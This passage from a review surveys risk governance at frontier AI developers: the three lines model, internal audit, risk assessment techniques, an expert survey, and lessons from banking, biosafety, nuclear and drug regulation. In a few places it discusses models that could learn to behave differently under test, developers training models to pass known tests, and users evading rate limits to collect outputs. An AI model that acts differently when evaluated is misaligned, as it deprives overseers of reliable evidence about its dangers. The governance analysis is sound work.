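| First | Research leads or product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products | Find, estimate and reduce the risks of their own models; comply with the law | Continuous reporting on risk levels, with risk registers and descriptions of particular models |
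| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance teams | Supply expertise, draft policies, monitor and challenge the first line | The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Check whether the other two lines work, using audits and outside testers | Directly, usually through the board's audit committee |

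In the first line, responsibility starts with whoever runs the individual project. For WaveNet, a DeepMind speech system that Google built into its voice assistant, this person would be WaveNet's research lead, not the manager of the assistant. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between two executives, because each could leave problems to the other.

Lawyers belong to the first line if they decide what the company must do to comply, and to the second if they only advise. An ethics board could share the work of internal audit if it is part of the company but independent of management.

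Schuett concludes that companies should probably not give second-line duties to the teams that work on technical safety, ethics and policy, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This is his most debatable choice, since these teams know the most about what could go wrong with a model. Without them, the job of challenging the researchers falls to risk managers and lawyers, who may not understand the research well enough to do it.

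### Three ways the model could reduce risk

Schuett's simplest argument is that the three lines model would reveal gaps in responsibility, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. Schuett cites the many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as a sign that something is going wrong, but concedes that there is no public data on how many came from such gaps.

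Schuett puts more weight on the argument that internal auditors would discover practices that look good on paper but fail in use. For example, a company might rely on a single list of possible risks or write a policy that anyone could get around. Schuett accepts the objection that companies may already take more care when the stakes are obviously high, such as before releasing a major model, but would not want to rely on this in less obvious cases.

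The remaining argument for internal audit is that it gives the board its own source of information. Directors can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, but most of them work part-time and depend on the executives to tell them what is happening. External auditors could also inform the board, but they may lack context, the company may not trust them with its secrets, and they see the company only at a single point in time.

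Schuett also considers whether the model would improve a company's reputation, hiring or credit rating, and mostly doubts that the effect would be large.

### A test result with and without internal audit

In an invented example, a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a new model gives novices substantial help in planning to make a dangerous virus. In the test, one group of novices uses a search engine, and another uses a search engine and the model. The threshold is a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups in the share of steps they get right, and the measured gap is 9 points.

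With an internal audit function, events go like this:

1. The research lead reports that the model is below the threshold and recommends release.
2. The risk team compares the report with the framework and finds that the testers recruited enough people and used the right threshold. The chief risk officer tells the board's risk committee that the risk is within the company's limit.
3. An internal auditor asks for the raw conversations. They show that the model refused 40% of the requests and that most participants then gave up, whereas a determined attacker would have kept rephrasing the request. The framework tells testers to use a version of the model that does not refuse, but they were short of time and used the ordinary one.
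4. The chief audit executive tells the audit committee that the test does not support the conclusion. The board orders a repeat, which takes three weeks and finds a gap of 21 points. The developer adds the safeguards before release.

Without internal audit, the process ends at the second step. Everything the chief risk officer told the board was accurate, since the gap was 9 points and the limit was 15. The directors have no other source inside the company and no reason to ask for the conversations, so the company releases the model with the weaker safeguards. The risk team could have found the mistake, but it saw only the report the research lead sent.

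The auditor in this story says that the board should not trust the test, not that the model is dangerous. The good outcome depends on the auditor understanding how refusals distort such a test and examining the test before the release. An auditor trained only in accounting might have just confirmed that the right people had signed the form.

### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

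Schuett (2023) developed this part of the model separately in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first released in May 2023 and revised in 2024. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that evaluates the company's risk management, is independent of senior management and reports to the board, though people also use the term for any check that a company carries out on itself. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells it about the size of the risks.

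Much of the argument concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, which Schuett says can mislead for four reasons. Developers may not test for a capability. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the world. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. And most tests measure what a model does without explaining why, so they would fail if a model learned to behave differently under test. Internal auditors could question the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results and, if they had the skills, run their own experiments.

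Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all commit in their frameworks to pause development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Since a pause would be very expensive, the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview people and read documents.

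Schuett uses OpenAI to show what can happen when a board does not trust the information it receives. In November 2023 the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important facts from them. Altman soon returned, and most of those directors left. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, since they are independent of management and can handle secret information, but notes that this is not a typical job for them.

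Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. It slows down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which would have added weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over a formally independent audit team. Few people know both auditing and AI, and a method for auditing frontier developers did not yet exist.

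Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, address some of the practical questions that Schuett left open. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of the company's governance (for example, who can override a decision to stop). They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer. They relied on judgement for these ratings because there was little experience to measure.

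They also compare ways of staffing and scheduling the work. An in-house team keeps secrets more easily, while an outside firm is more independent. A chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists can get some of both advantages. Scheduling is harder. Major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an annual audit would miss most of them. In the invented case, that would mean finding the refusals after the model was in use.

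### What the banks' experience is worth

Most large companies say they use the three lines model, but there is very little evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, in banks or anywhere else. In 2018, Howard Davies, a former head of the Financial Services Authority, and Maria Zhivitskaya called its effectiveness untested, a decade after the financial crisis that made it popular.

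Plenty of evidence shows that companies adopt the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% at financial institutions. Both surveys relied on internal auditors, who form the model's third line, and neither measured whether the model worked.

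Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. One study surveyed chief audit executives at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger financial controls and less fraud. This evidence supports Schuett's case slightly, but managers' perceptions of risk are subjective, and detecting fraud is a different task from finding a flaw in a test of a language model.

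In a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto identified four weaknesses of the model in banking. First-line staff were rewarded for profit, so they put it ahead of caution. Risk departments were too close to the people they were supposed to check, and often lacked the skill to challenge them. Internal auditors could also lack the knowledge they needed. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of supervisors and external auditors, who would work closely with internal audit. Other critics complained that the model was bureaucratic, that risk departments did not realise they saw only what the first line chose to show them, and that the model gave a false sense of security, because no one may take responsibility when several people share it.

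All of these problems could be worse at a frontier developer. Its researchers compete to release models quickly, and other researchers have much of the knowledge needed to challenge them. Banks at least have supervisors with long experience and legal powers to back up the third line.

Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but thinks companies should respond by implementing the model better, not by replacing it. Schuett concedes that the paper's discussion is theoretical and often rests on "abstract plausibility considerations". Even good evidence from banks, Schuett adds, might not apply to AI companies, because they are organised around research and the risks of AI are broader than those of most products. The model's success would depend mostly on how a company set it up.

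The point about poor implementation is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, because a defender can always say that a bank that collapsed with three lines in place had implemented them badly. For this reason, Schuett treats past scandals as weak evidence against the model. He also treats its popularity as weak evidence in its favour. Internal audit seems a plausible remedy for the real problem of boards depending on executives for information, but the case for the whole three-line structure is weaker.

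### Ten techniques from other industries

A company that has divided up responsibility for risk still needs ways to find risks and judge their size. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods of doing this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs as well as people, or better, on a wide range of mental tasks. The paper is about companies that aim to build it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

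They began with IEC 31010, an international standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques. They then searched textbooks and official guidelines from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and consulted risk managers, which gave them more than 100 techniques. They removed those that cover only business risks, those that ignore rare disasters, those designed to make people reliable at routine tasks, and many of those designed for hardware failures. From the rest they chose ten, favouring techniques that handle complicated interactions, combine different people's views and look ahead.

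| Stage | Technique | What people do | Advice to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Start from a bad event and keep asking why it might happen | Recommended |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for empty ones | Strongly recommended |
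| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw how events influence each other, including feedback loops | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect experts' forecasts, share the reasons anonymously, and let the experts revise | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Ask how each event would change the chance of the others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Map the causes and consequences of one event, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
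| Analysis | STPA | Ask how controls could fail to keep a whole system safe | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer set questions before a routine decision | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rank risks by severity and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett's exclusion of methods for routine human work is now dated. They left these methods out because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe, but said that companies should reconsider if employees began overseeing dangerous systems. Reading alerts about an AI agent through a night shift is routine work of this kind, and industries such as aviation know a good deal about how people doing such work miss things.

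Bow tie analysis is one of the easiest of the ten techniques to follow. The analyst draws a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls meant to prevent the event go between the causes and the event, and controls meant to limit the damage go between the event and the consequences.

In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the event is that users get around the limit on how many requests they may send to a model. They might open several accounts, steal other customers' access keys, or use one key on many devices at once. On the left of the diagram are the developer's ways to prevent this, which include verifying users, limiting requests from each internet address and capping the number of devices per key. On the right, one consequence is that somebody collects enough of the model's output to train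 another model. The developer can limit that damage with automatic alerts for unusual activity, human review and account suspensions. A fuller version adds the conditions that would weaken each control, and further controls against those conditions.

The drawing has five or six barriers, but it does not show that a single tactic can defeat two of them. Suppose an attacker spreads the requests over 1,000 accounts, each with its own internet address. No address exceeds its limit, so the control on the left fails, and no account looks unusual, so the alert on the right fails too. Similarly, a bow tie would not show that a shared power supply could disable both the gauge and the switch in the petrol depot of the first section. Koessler and Schuett warn that the technique leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They advise companies to start with it and to use STPA for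 the more complex problems.

The evidence for the other techniques is mixed. For short-term forecasts and known quantities, the Delphi technique usually beats both unstructured group discussion and the average of individual guesses. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise on mental health care in the United States, whose participants were right about 14 of 18 scenarios. They found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis. Risk matrices are easy to use, but a risk's rating can depend on how finely the risk is described. Splitting "theft of the model" into ten kinds gives ten smaller risks, each of which may look acceptable.

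Koessler and Schuett argue that AI companies should not skip the obvious step of using these techniques, which they do not claim are new to risk managers. They say the techniques will not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, and they leave open how much risk a company should accept. Without an answer, a company can fill in a risk matrix and still not know which squares mean it should stop a release. Schuett had already found this problem in Article 9.

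### What 51 experts said in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked experts which practices AGI companies should follow. A team at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran it between 26 April and 8 May 2023, inviting 92 people and receiving 51 responses (55.4%). About half the respondents worked at AI labs, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations. They rated their agreement with up to 50 statements on a five-point scale.

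On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Agreement was 98% each for assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, restrictions on use, and red teaming (in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave).

Support for the tools of corporate risk management was broad but weaker.

| Practice | Agreed | "I don't know" |
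|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | 86.3% | 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | 81.1% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| Enterprise risk management framework | 56.9% | 25.5% |

The statement in the bottom row was that AI labs should have an enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide scheme for handling risks. It gave as examples ISO 31000 and a framework for AI from the US standards agency NIST. A quarter of the experts could not say whether labs should have one, the highest share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many did not know what such a framework was, and partly blame their own wording. The three lines model was not among the 50 statements, though one respondent suggested it as a missing practice.

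The agreement is less impressive than the percentages make it look, partly because the statements were abstract and mentioned no costs. It is easy to agree that a company should take "extensive measures" against risk. The researchers also chose the sample themselves, and acknowledge that it was probably biased towards people they knew. Lab employees were more favourable than academics across the survey as a whole, but they rated internal audit lower, at an average of 1.12 against 1.73 on a scale from -2 to 2. That difference was not statistically significant with so few people.

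The 2023 results reflect what specialists in AI safety and governance thought of practices from other industries. People from those industries might have chosen different practices, and Schuett and colleagues recommend that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power.

### Which developers have adopted the model

In December 2022 Schuett found no AI company that appeared to have adopted the whole three lines model. The big technology companies had part of it. Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, both had internal audit functions, but Schuett thought audit teams at such companies often neglected AI's risks to society. The medium-sized labs usually had neither an internal audit team nor a dedicated risk management team.

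Little had changed by the 2024 revision of Schuett's paper on internal audit. Frontier developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, or to use the three lines model. Schuett relied on public information, and a company could have any of these under another name. Some developers had created groups for related work. OpenAI had announced a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several parts of the company, and Anthropic had a team whose job was to show how its methods for controlling models could fail. Schuett compared that team's experiments with those that skilled internal auditors might run, but an internal audit function must also be independent of management and report to the board.

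The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, applied the three lines model to frontier developers in a 2024 report by Ben Robinson and James Ginns, "Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies". Ginns had commented on Schuett's 2022 paper and taken part in the 2023 survey. *GPT-4o*, a post in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, contains a chatbot's summary of the report. According to that summary, the report mainly found that risk management was ad hoc and fragmented, with no overall structure. A chatbot's summary of a report is poor evidence of its findings, though this one agrees with Schuett's 2024 account.

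In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues wrote that outside checks on AI developers had grown but remained narrow. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research tested particular models, and developers obtained certificates for their information security. There was little evidence that anyone provided assurance about a developer's governance as a whole, or about whether it followed its own safety framework. By then the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required signatories to make somebody responsible for giving the board that assurance, though it let them decide whether to set up an internal audit team.

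## Commissioned studies of other industries, 2022 to 2025

Koessler and Schuett collected techniques that a company could use by itself. Airlines and nuclear operators use such techniques partly because outsiders inspect, license or insure them, but few outsiders do this for AI companies. Between 2022 and 2025, think tanks, a foundation, a state government and a technology company sponsored studies of how other industries set and enforce their standards, to learn what might work for AI.

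### Five industries in five workshop sessions

From July to October 2022, two Washington think tanks, CNAS (the Center for a New American Security) and CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology), ran five workshop sessions on standards in banking, worker safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports the lessons. People who knew these industries, including a physician, a banking lawyer and a former US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, presented the cases to a group from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. Most of the group had some experience with AI.

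Medical device regulation illustrates a risk in regulating any product that keeps changing. In the United States, a new device can reach the market faster if it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called its predicate. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, but after several generations the newest can have little in common with the one originally tested, a problem critics call predicate creep.

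Suppose a regulator applied the same rule to language models (the figures are invented). A developer tests version 1 thoroughly and finds that it completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks. An update can skip the full tests if a quick check shows that its completion rate is no more than 3 percentage points above the previous version's. Ten updates each add 2 points, so all ten skip the full tests, and the model now completes 25% of the tasks.

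Narayanan and colleagues think substantial equivalence suits AI even less than it suits devices. A device's danger usually comes from a known feature, such as an electric current above a certain strength, but nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a model. Even an unchanged model can behave differently in a new setting. They want government agencies to decide in advance how much change should trigger a new test.

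An international banking standard lets the most important banks choose, within a set range, how large a buffer to hold against failure. According to the workshop's speaker, banks typically choose the riskiest option allowed because it is the most profitable. By the same logic, if a rule let AI developers choose anywhere from 50 to 500 hours of outside testing, most would choose 50.

The worker safety case study was largely about delay. Between 1981 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, which is longer than GPT-3 has existed. The agency keeps its advisers separate from its inspectors so that a small firm can ask for help without risking a fine. Narayanan and colleagues proposed that Congress set up a similar advice office for AI.

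Some of their proposals went further than the evidence supported. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publicly lists countries that do too little against money laundering, and 72 of the 98 countries it had listed later reformed enough to leave the list. Narayanan and colleagues call the lists effective and suggest an equivalent for AI that would name companies as well as countries. But the figure shows only that countries changed their systems enough to satisfy the task force, not whether money laundering fell.

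### Karnofsky's call for paid case studies

On 26 May 2023, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy offered to pay people to study standards in other industries. *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (Karnofsky, 2023) began by describing how AI safety standards might come about. A government agency, non-profit or industry association would publish a rule, for example that companies should test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing and, if it can, not deploy it until certain protections are in place. Some companies would sign up because they agreed with the rule, others to please staff and customers or to put pressure on competitors. Breaking the promise would then be embarrassing, and governments might eventually turn the standard into law.

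Karnofsky said that people he spoke to disagreed about almost every step of this, including who should write the standards, how expensive a standard could be before companies refused it, whether outsiders should check companies' claims, and how to find outsiders who were both neutral and well informed. He thought standards were very hard to design from first principles, and hoped that other industries had already spent decades solving the same problems.

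He wanted case studies of standards for high-stakes activities, such as handling dangerous pathogens, running nuclear plants and testing drugs. He preferred standards that require auditors to be creative or suspicious, because finding out what an AI model can do takes more ingenuity than a routine check such as counting hens in a barn. He was most interested in voluntary standards, especially ones that had shaped later laws, and in standards aimed at public welfare rather than quality or compatibility. He also asked for examples of failure and suggested the credit rating agencies, which misjudged the risk of many investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

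Karnofsky had already tried the method himself in a short study of farm animal welfare standards, based on a conversation with one expert, Lewis Bollard. One lesson was that the first version of a standard matters a great deal, because later revisions tend to keep roughly the same level of ambition and participation. Another was that a public promise has some force even without audits, since a company that falsely claims to comply may be committing consumer fraud.

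Authors earned at least $75 an hour, by default for up to 50 hours. Karnofsky wanted 10 to 50 pages in most cases, with citations and quotations for every important claim and a summary of a few pages. He thought authors did not need to be experts, as long as they could find the information by reading and by interviewing experts. He recommended language models as research tools but warned that they made mistakes. For example, one had generated a claim about the origin of the highest laboratory biosafety level, and he could find no source for it.

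Fifty hours is enough time for an outsider to describe how a standard works. Judging whether it is effective is harder, and an outsider can easily mistake an ineffective standard for an effective one, or the reverse. Karnofsky, for example, had heard that some financial regulators work every day in the offices of the companies they supervise. When somebody questioned this, he could not confirm it and crossed it out as probably wrong. But American regulators have long stationed examiners full-time at the largest banks, as a bank supervisor could have quickly confirmed.

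### The forty studies on the list

More than a year later, *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024) provided a 40-entry list of the studies whose authors had agreed to share them. The project had paid for most of the studies directly, but some authors worked without pay or adapted something they had written for another purpose.

| Sector | Entries | Examples and their authors |
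|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and chemicals | 8 | Canadian biosecurity rules (Rose Hadshar); ethics boards for medical research (Jeffrey Heninger) |
| Nuclear | 6 | International nuclear safeguards (Moritz von Knebel); US regulation of nuclear power (Alejandro Ortega) |
| Finance | 5 | The Basel Accords (Conrad Kunadu); security rules for payment cards (Conor Brownell) |
| Aviation | 4 | Safety audits of airlines (Morgan Simpson and Robert Trager); the US aviation regulator (Patrick Levermore) |
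| Information security | 2 | The history of ISO's security standards (Nikhil Mulani) |
| Environment | 2 | The Forest Stewardship Council (Kevin Frazier) |
| Miscellaneous | 13 | Fair trade (Jamie Harris); doping controls in boxing (Ben Williamson); Apollo 11 and the risk of life from the moon (Georgia Ray) |

Von Knebel wrote six of the studies, including two on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts. A few studies are not about other industries. One covers an American risk management framework for AI, and another, by Joe O'Brien, Zoe Williams and Shaun Ee, covers how a developer could withdraw an AI model after releasing it. More than half of the studies are online documents rather than published articles, so most of them probably never went through formal peer review.

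Karnofsky found the studies informative and helpful. He had intended to write up his reflections on the whole set, but in June 2024 he explained that this had taken him too long and that he was publishing only the list for now. He does not seem to have published the reflections since, so the project has no public comparison of its cases. Readers who want to know whether banking and aviation support the same conclusions have to compare the studies themselves. Two studies of banking and one of pathogens show how much the set varies in method and quality.

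### The Basel Accords

The Basel Accords are international rules on how much of its owners' money, or capital, a bank must have. If loans go bad, the owners lose this money before the depositors lose theirs. The first version, Basel I (1988), set a minimum ratio:

capital ÷ (the sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

Suppose a bank holds $100 million each in bonds from rich governments (weight 0%), mortgages (50%) and loans to companies (100%). Its weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = $150 million, so it needs at least $12 million of capital. A bank can easily game this simple formula by lending to shaky companies instead of solid ones, because the loans have the same weight but pay more interest. Basel II (2004) used finer weights and let large banks calculate some of them with their own models. Basel III followed in 2010, after the financial crisis.

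Kunadu spent about six weeks reading about the Basel Accords and interviewing experts. In 1974 the German bank Herstatt collapsed after betting badly on the dollar, leaving American banks with losses. Central bankers from a small group of rich countries then set up the committee that still writes the rules. American officials later pushed for a common minimum for bank capital, partly because they feared competition from Japanese banks, which could hold less. More than 100 jurisdictions have since adopted the accords, though compliance varies.

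Kunadu concluded from this history that a standard can start out simple and imperfect if its drafters keep revising it, and that agreement comes from years of constant consultation. Kunadu was unenthusiastic about trying to write a Basel-like international standard for AI soon, and expected such an effort to do worse without early disasters to motivate it. Voluntary standards seemed more promising to Kunadu, mainly as a way to build the staff and institutions that later standards would need.

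This caution is well founded. The bankers could agree because they knew what a banking crisis looked like. They could also regulate a quantity, since assets and capital are both sums of money, even if the risk weights are crude. A frontier developer has no equivalent of the 8% capital requirement. It can measure the computing power used to train a model, but that is a poor indicator of how much harm the model could do.

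### Bank stress tests

Stress tests check whether a bank would survive a particular disaster. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft, Judge describes the usual procedure. The regulator invents a scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to work out how the bank would fare.

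The anonymous study on Karnofsky's list relies mostly on published research. Its best material is on the failure of stress tests at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies. Both easily passed their regulator's tests before 2008, then needed $191 billion of public money. The regulator had to tell the companies in full about any change to its model, and it had not updated the model since first building it with data from the early 1990s. House prices fell by 13% in the harshest scenario, but by 18% in reality.

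The author contrasts this with the US Federal Reserve's tests, introduced in 2009, and attributes their success to the Federal Reserve's independence from politicians and its refusal to show banks its models. Share prices moved unusually when the results came out, which suggests that investors learned something new from them. The author admits that crises are too rare for anyone to show that the tests prevent them. Elsewhere, the author is too generous in treating UBS's 2023 takeover of Credit Suisse as a success because it needed no public bailout. The Swiss government had to guarantee part of UBS's possible losses to get the deal through.

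The author draws two lessons for AI. Developers should not know the details of a safety test in advance, because they could train a model to pass it. They also should not pay the testers, because the rating agencies depended on fees from the banks whose products they rated. Both lessons are plausible, but bankers now disagree about the first. A 2026 commentary from the events company Informa Connect still praises the stress test as an answer to banks' habit of gaming any rule they fully know. Yet in October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and scenarios for public comment. A piece from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) argues that current tests make the financial system look far safer than it is.

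Schuett raised the problem that AI models could learn to behave differently when tested. Bank regulators don't face this problem when they test loan books.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The most careful of the three studies, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It examines the Federal Select Agent Program, which adds a licence to management-based regulation. American laboratories must register with the program before they may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. To register, a laboratory needs FBI background checks, an inspection, and written plans for preventing and responding to theft and accidents. Inspectors return every three years to renew the registration and at least once in between, often without notice.

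The programme covers research as well as finished products, unlike most American regulation. This is relevant to AI because somebody could steal a dangerous model before its developer releases it.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the programme has made the country safer. It suspended or revoked the registrations of ten organisations from 2003 to 2016, a period when about 300 were registered. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests to carry out experiments that might need special permission. Twenty needed it, and the programme refused eight. The study also draws on interviews with three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of the two agencies that run the programme. All three had experience of its inspections and considered registration effective.

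The figures show that the programme sometimes refuses requests, but not how many accidents it prevented. Former inspectors are also likely to view inspection favourably, though one of the three, who had since moved to a senior post at a laboratory under the programme, complained that a colleague faced a year's wait for permission.

The programme's main weakness is that it relies on a list of pathogens. A list suits known dangers with known remedies, and inspectors can check compliance without being leading scientists. But it leaves out pathogens that somebody might engineer in future, which could be the most dangerous. Canada also keeps a list, but requires laboratories to assess the risk of other potentially dangerous research before they get a licence. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar mixture for AI, with fixed tests for known dangers and case-by-case judgement for the rest.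 They warn that judgement may fail when experts disagree widely about what a model will be able to do, and suggest slowing development in that case.

They write that some of the lessons do not rest on evidence from the programme. For instance, experts already had reasons to favour licences for AI developers, and the programme only provides a model of what a licence could look like. Many studies of this kind probably draw some of their lessons the same way but don't say so.

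The Federal Select Agent Program has also changed since 2023. It had 230 registered organisations in 2024 and now covers 63 agents and toxins. Williams, Popescu and Berke (2025) suggested further fixes in *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

### Aviation and nuclear power, from commission to publication

Simpson and Trager contributed two entries to Karnofsky's list, one on airline safety audits and one on lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. Ortega contributed one on nuclear regulation. In January 2025 the three published *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an article on safety schemes that aviation and nuclear companies run among themselves. They used regulatory documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories. They drew four lessons from each industry and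 turned them into five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators.

The best-known scheme of this kind in nuclear power is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant, grade it and report the result to the company's chief executive. The grade stays confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because every operator believed that one more accident anywhere could close the whole industry. A government regulator that could shut a plant backed the institute's advice.

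Simpson and colleagues addressed their recommendations to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up in 2023. The forum resembles the nuclear institute more in its membership than in its powers. According to an article in the law and security publication Lawfare, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, but it had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Its members may not feel like hostages of each other either, because a developer may expect to gain a rival's customers if the rival's model causes a scandal.

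The article named a second consortium, which the US AI Safety Institute had organised. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute and dropped "safety" from its title.

### Drug regulation, tobacco and Microsoft's eight domains

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, sponsored a study of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, "Safe before sale" (2023). A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show that the drug is safe and that it works, usually through several rounds of trials on growing numbers of people. The FDA can refuse approval at the end, which gives the company a strong reason to produce the evidence. The institute proposed a similar system for the most capable AI models, with checks at several points before release and the burden of proof on the developer.

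The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, published "Lessons from the FDA for AI" in 2024, after consulting specialists on the agency. The report emphasized the evidence that the FDA obtains through its power to refuse approval more than the power itself. Before the modern FDA, nobody systematically collected evidence on whether drugs worked. AI Now thought that requiring proof of benefits as well as safety could reveal just as much about AI.

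Regulators approve a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, after trials show that it works for that use. A general-purpose model has no stated use to test, which was also the problem with applying Article 9 of the AI Act to it. AI Now therefore thought that FDA-style rules would suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others.

A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 published the "California Report on Frontier AI Policy" in June 2025. Most of its historical cases were failures. Tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking, oil companies had privately made good forecasts of global warming, and the early designers of the internet had given too little thought to security. The group concluded from the first two cases that a government should not leave companies to decide alone what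 the public learns about their products. It recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

In 2025, Microsoft commissioned its own studies from independent experts on eight domains: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Judge's study of stress tests was one of them. The experts examined how each field tests its products and what happens to the results. The fields' methods range from strict approval before sale to looser, more adaptable testing, which suggests that testing should vary with the technology and its use.

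### How the choice of cases shapes the lessons

In each of these projects, the cases fitted the sponsor's interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now both favour strong public regulation, and they studied one of the strictest regulators in the world. Microsoft, which sells AI, covered a range of approaches in which approval before sale is only one option. Karnofsky asked mainly for studies of voluntary standards, and he hoped that AI safety standards would start out voluntary. This can happen without anyone distorting a study, because the choice of industry strongly influences the lesson drawn from it.

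Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, a company that such standards would bind. In his call, he thanks her among the people who suggested examples. He has acknowledged the conflict of interest, though he objects when people infer his opinion on particular questions from it. He has since joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the design of its safety framework.

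A more general problem is that researchers tend to study industries that are safe now. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan looked for features shared by nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation to learn what made such technologies safe. Comparing four industries is better than relying on one because it filters out features peculiar to a single industry. But a study of four safe industries cannot show whether a dangerous industry has the same features, and if one does, those features cannot be what made the four safe. RAND researchers studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They combined case studies with interviews and reading, which helps to check the facts but does not solve this problem.

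The workshops covered the failure of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women after inadequate testing, and the stress test study covers the failures of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Most of the projects, however, study something that survived and use failures as warnings. California's report is the main exception.

### Where the comparisons break down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison argue that AI has thousands of purposes, unlike a nuclear weapon, and that software is easy to copy and harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. They also say that companies rather than governments build frontier AI, that experts disagree much more about its dangers, and that the technology changes faster.

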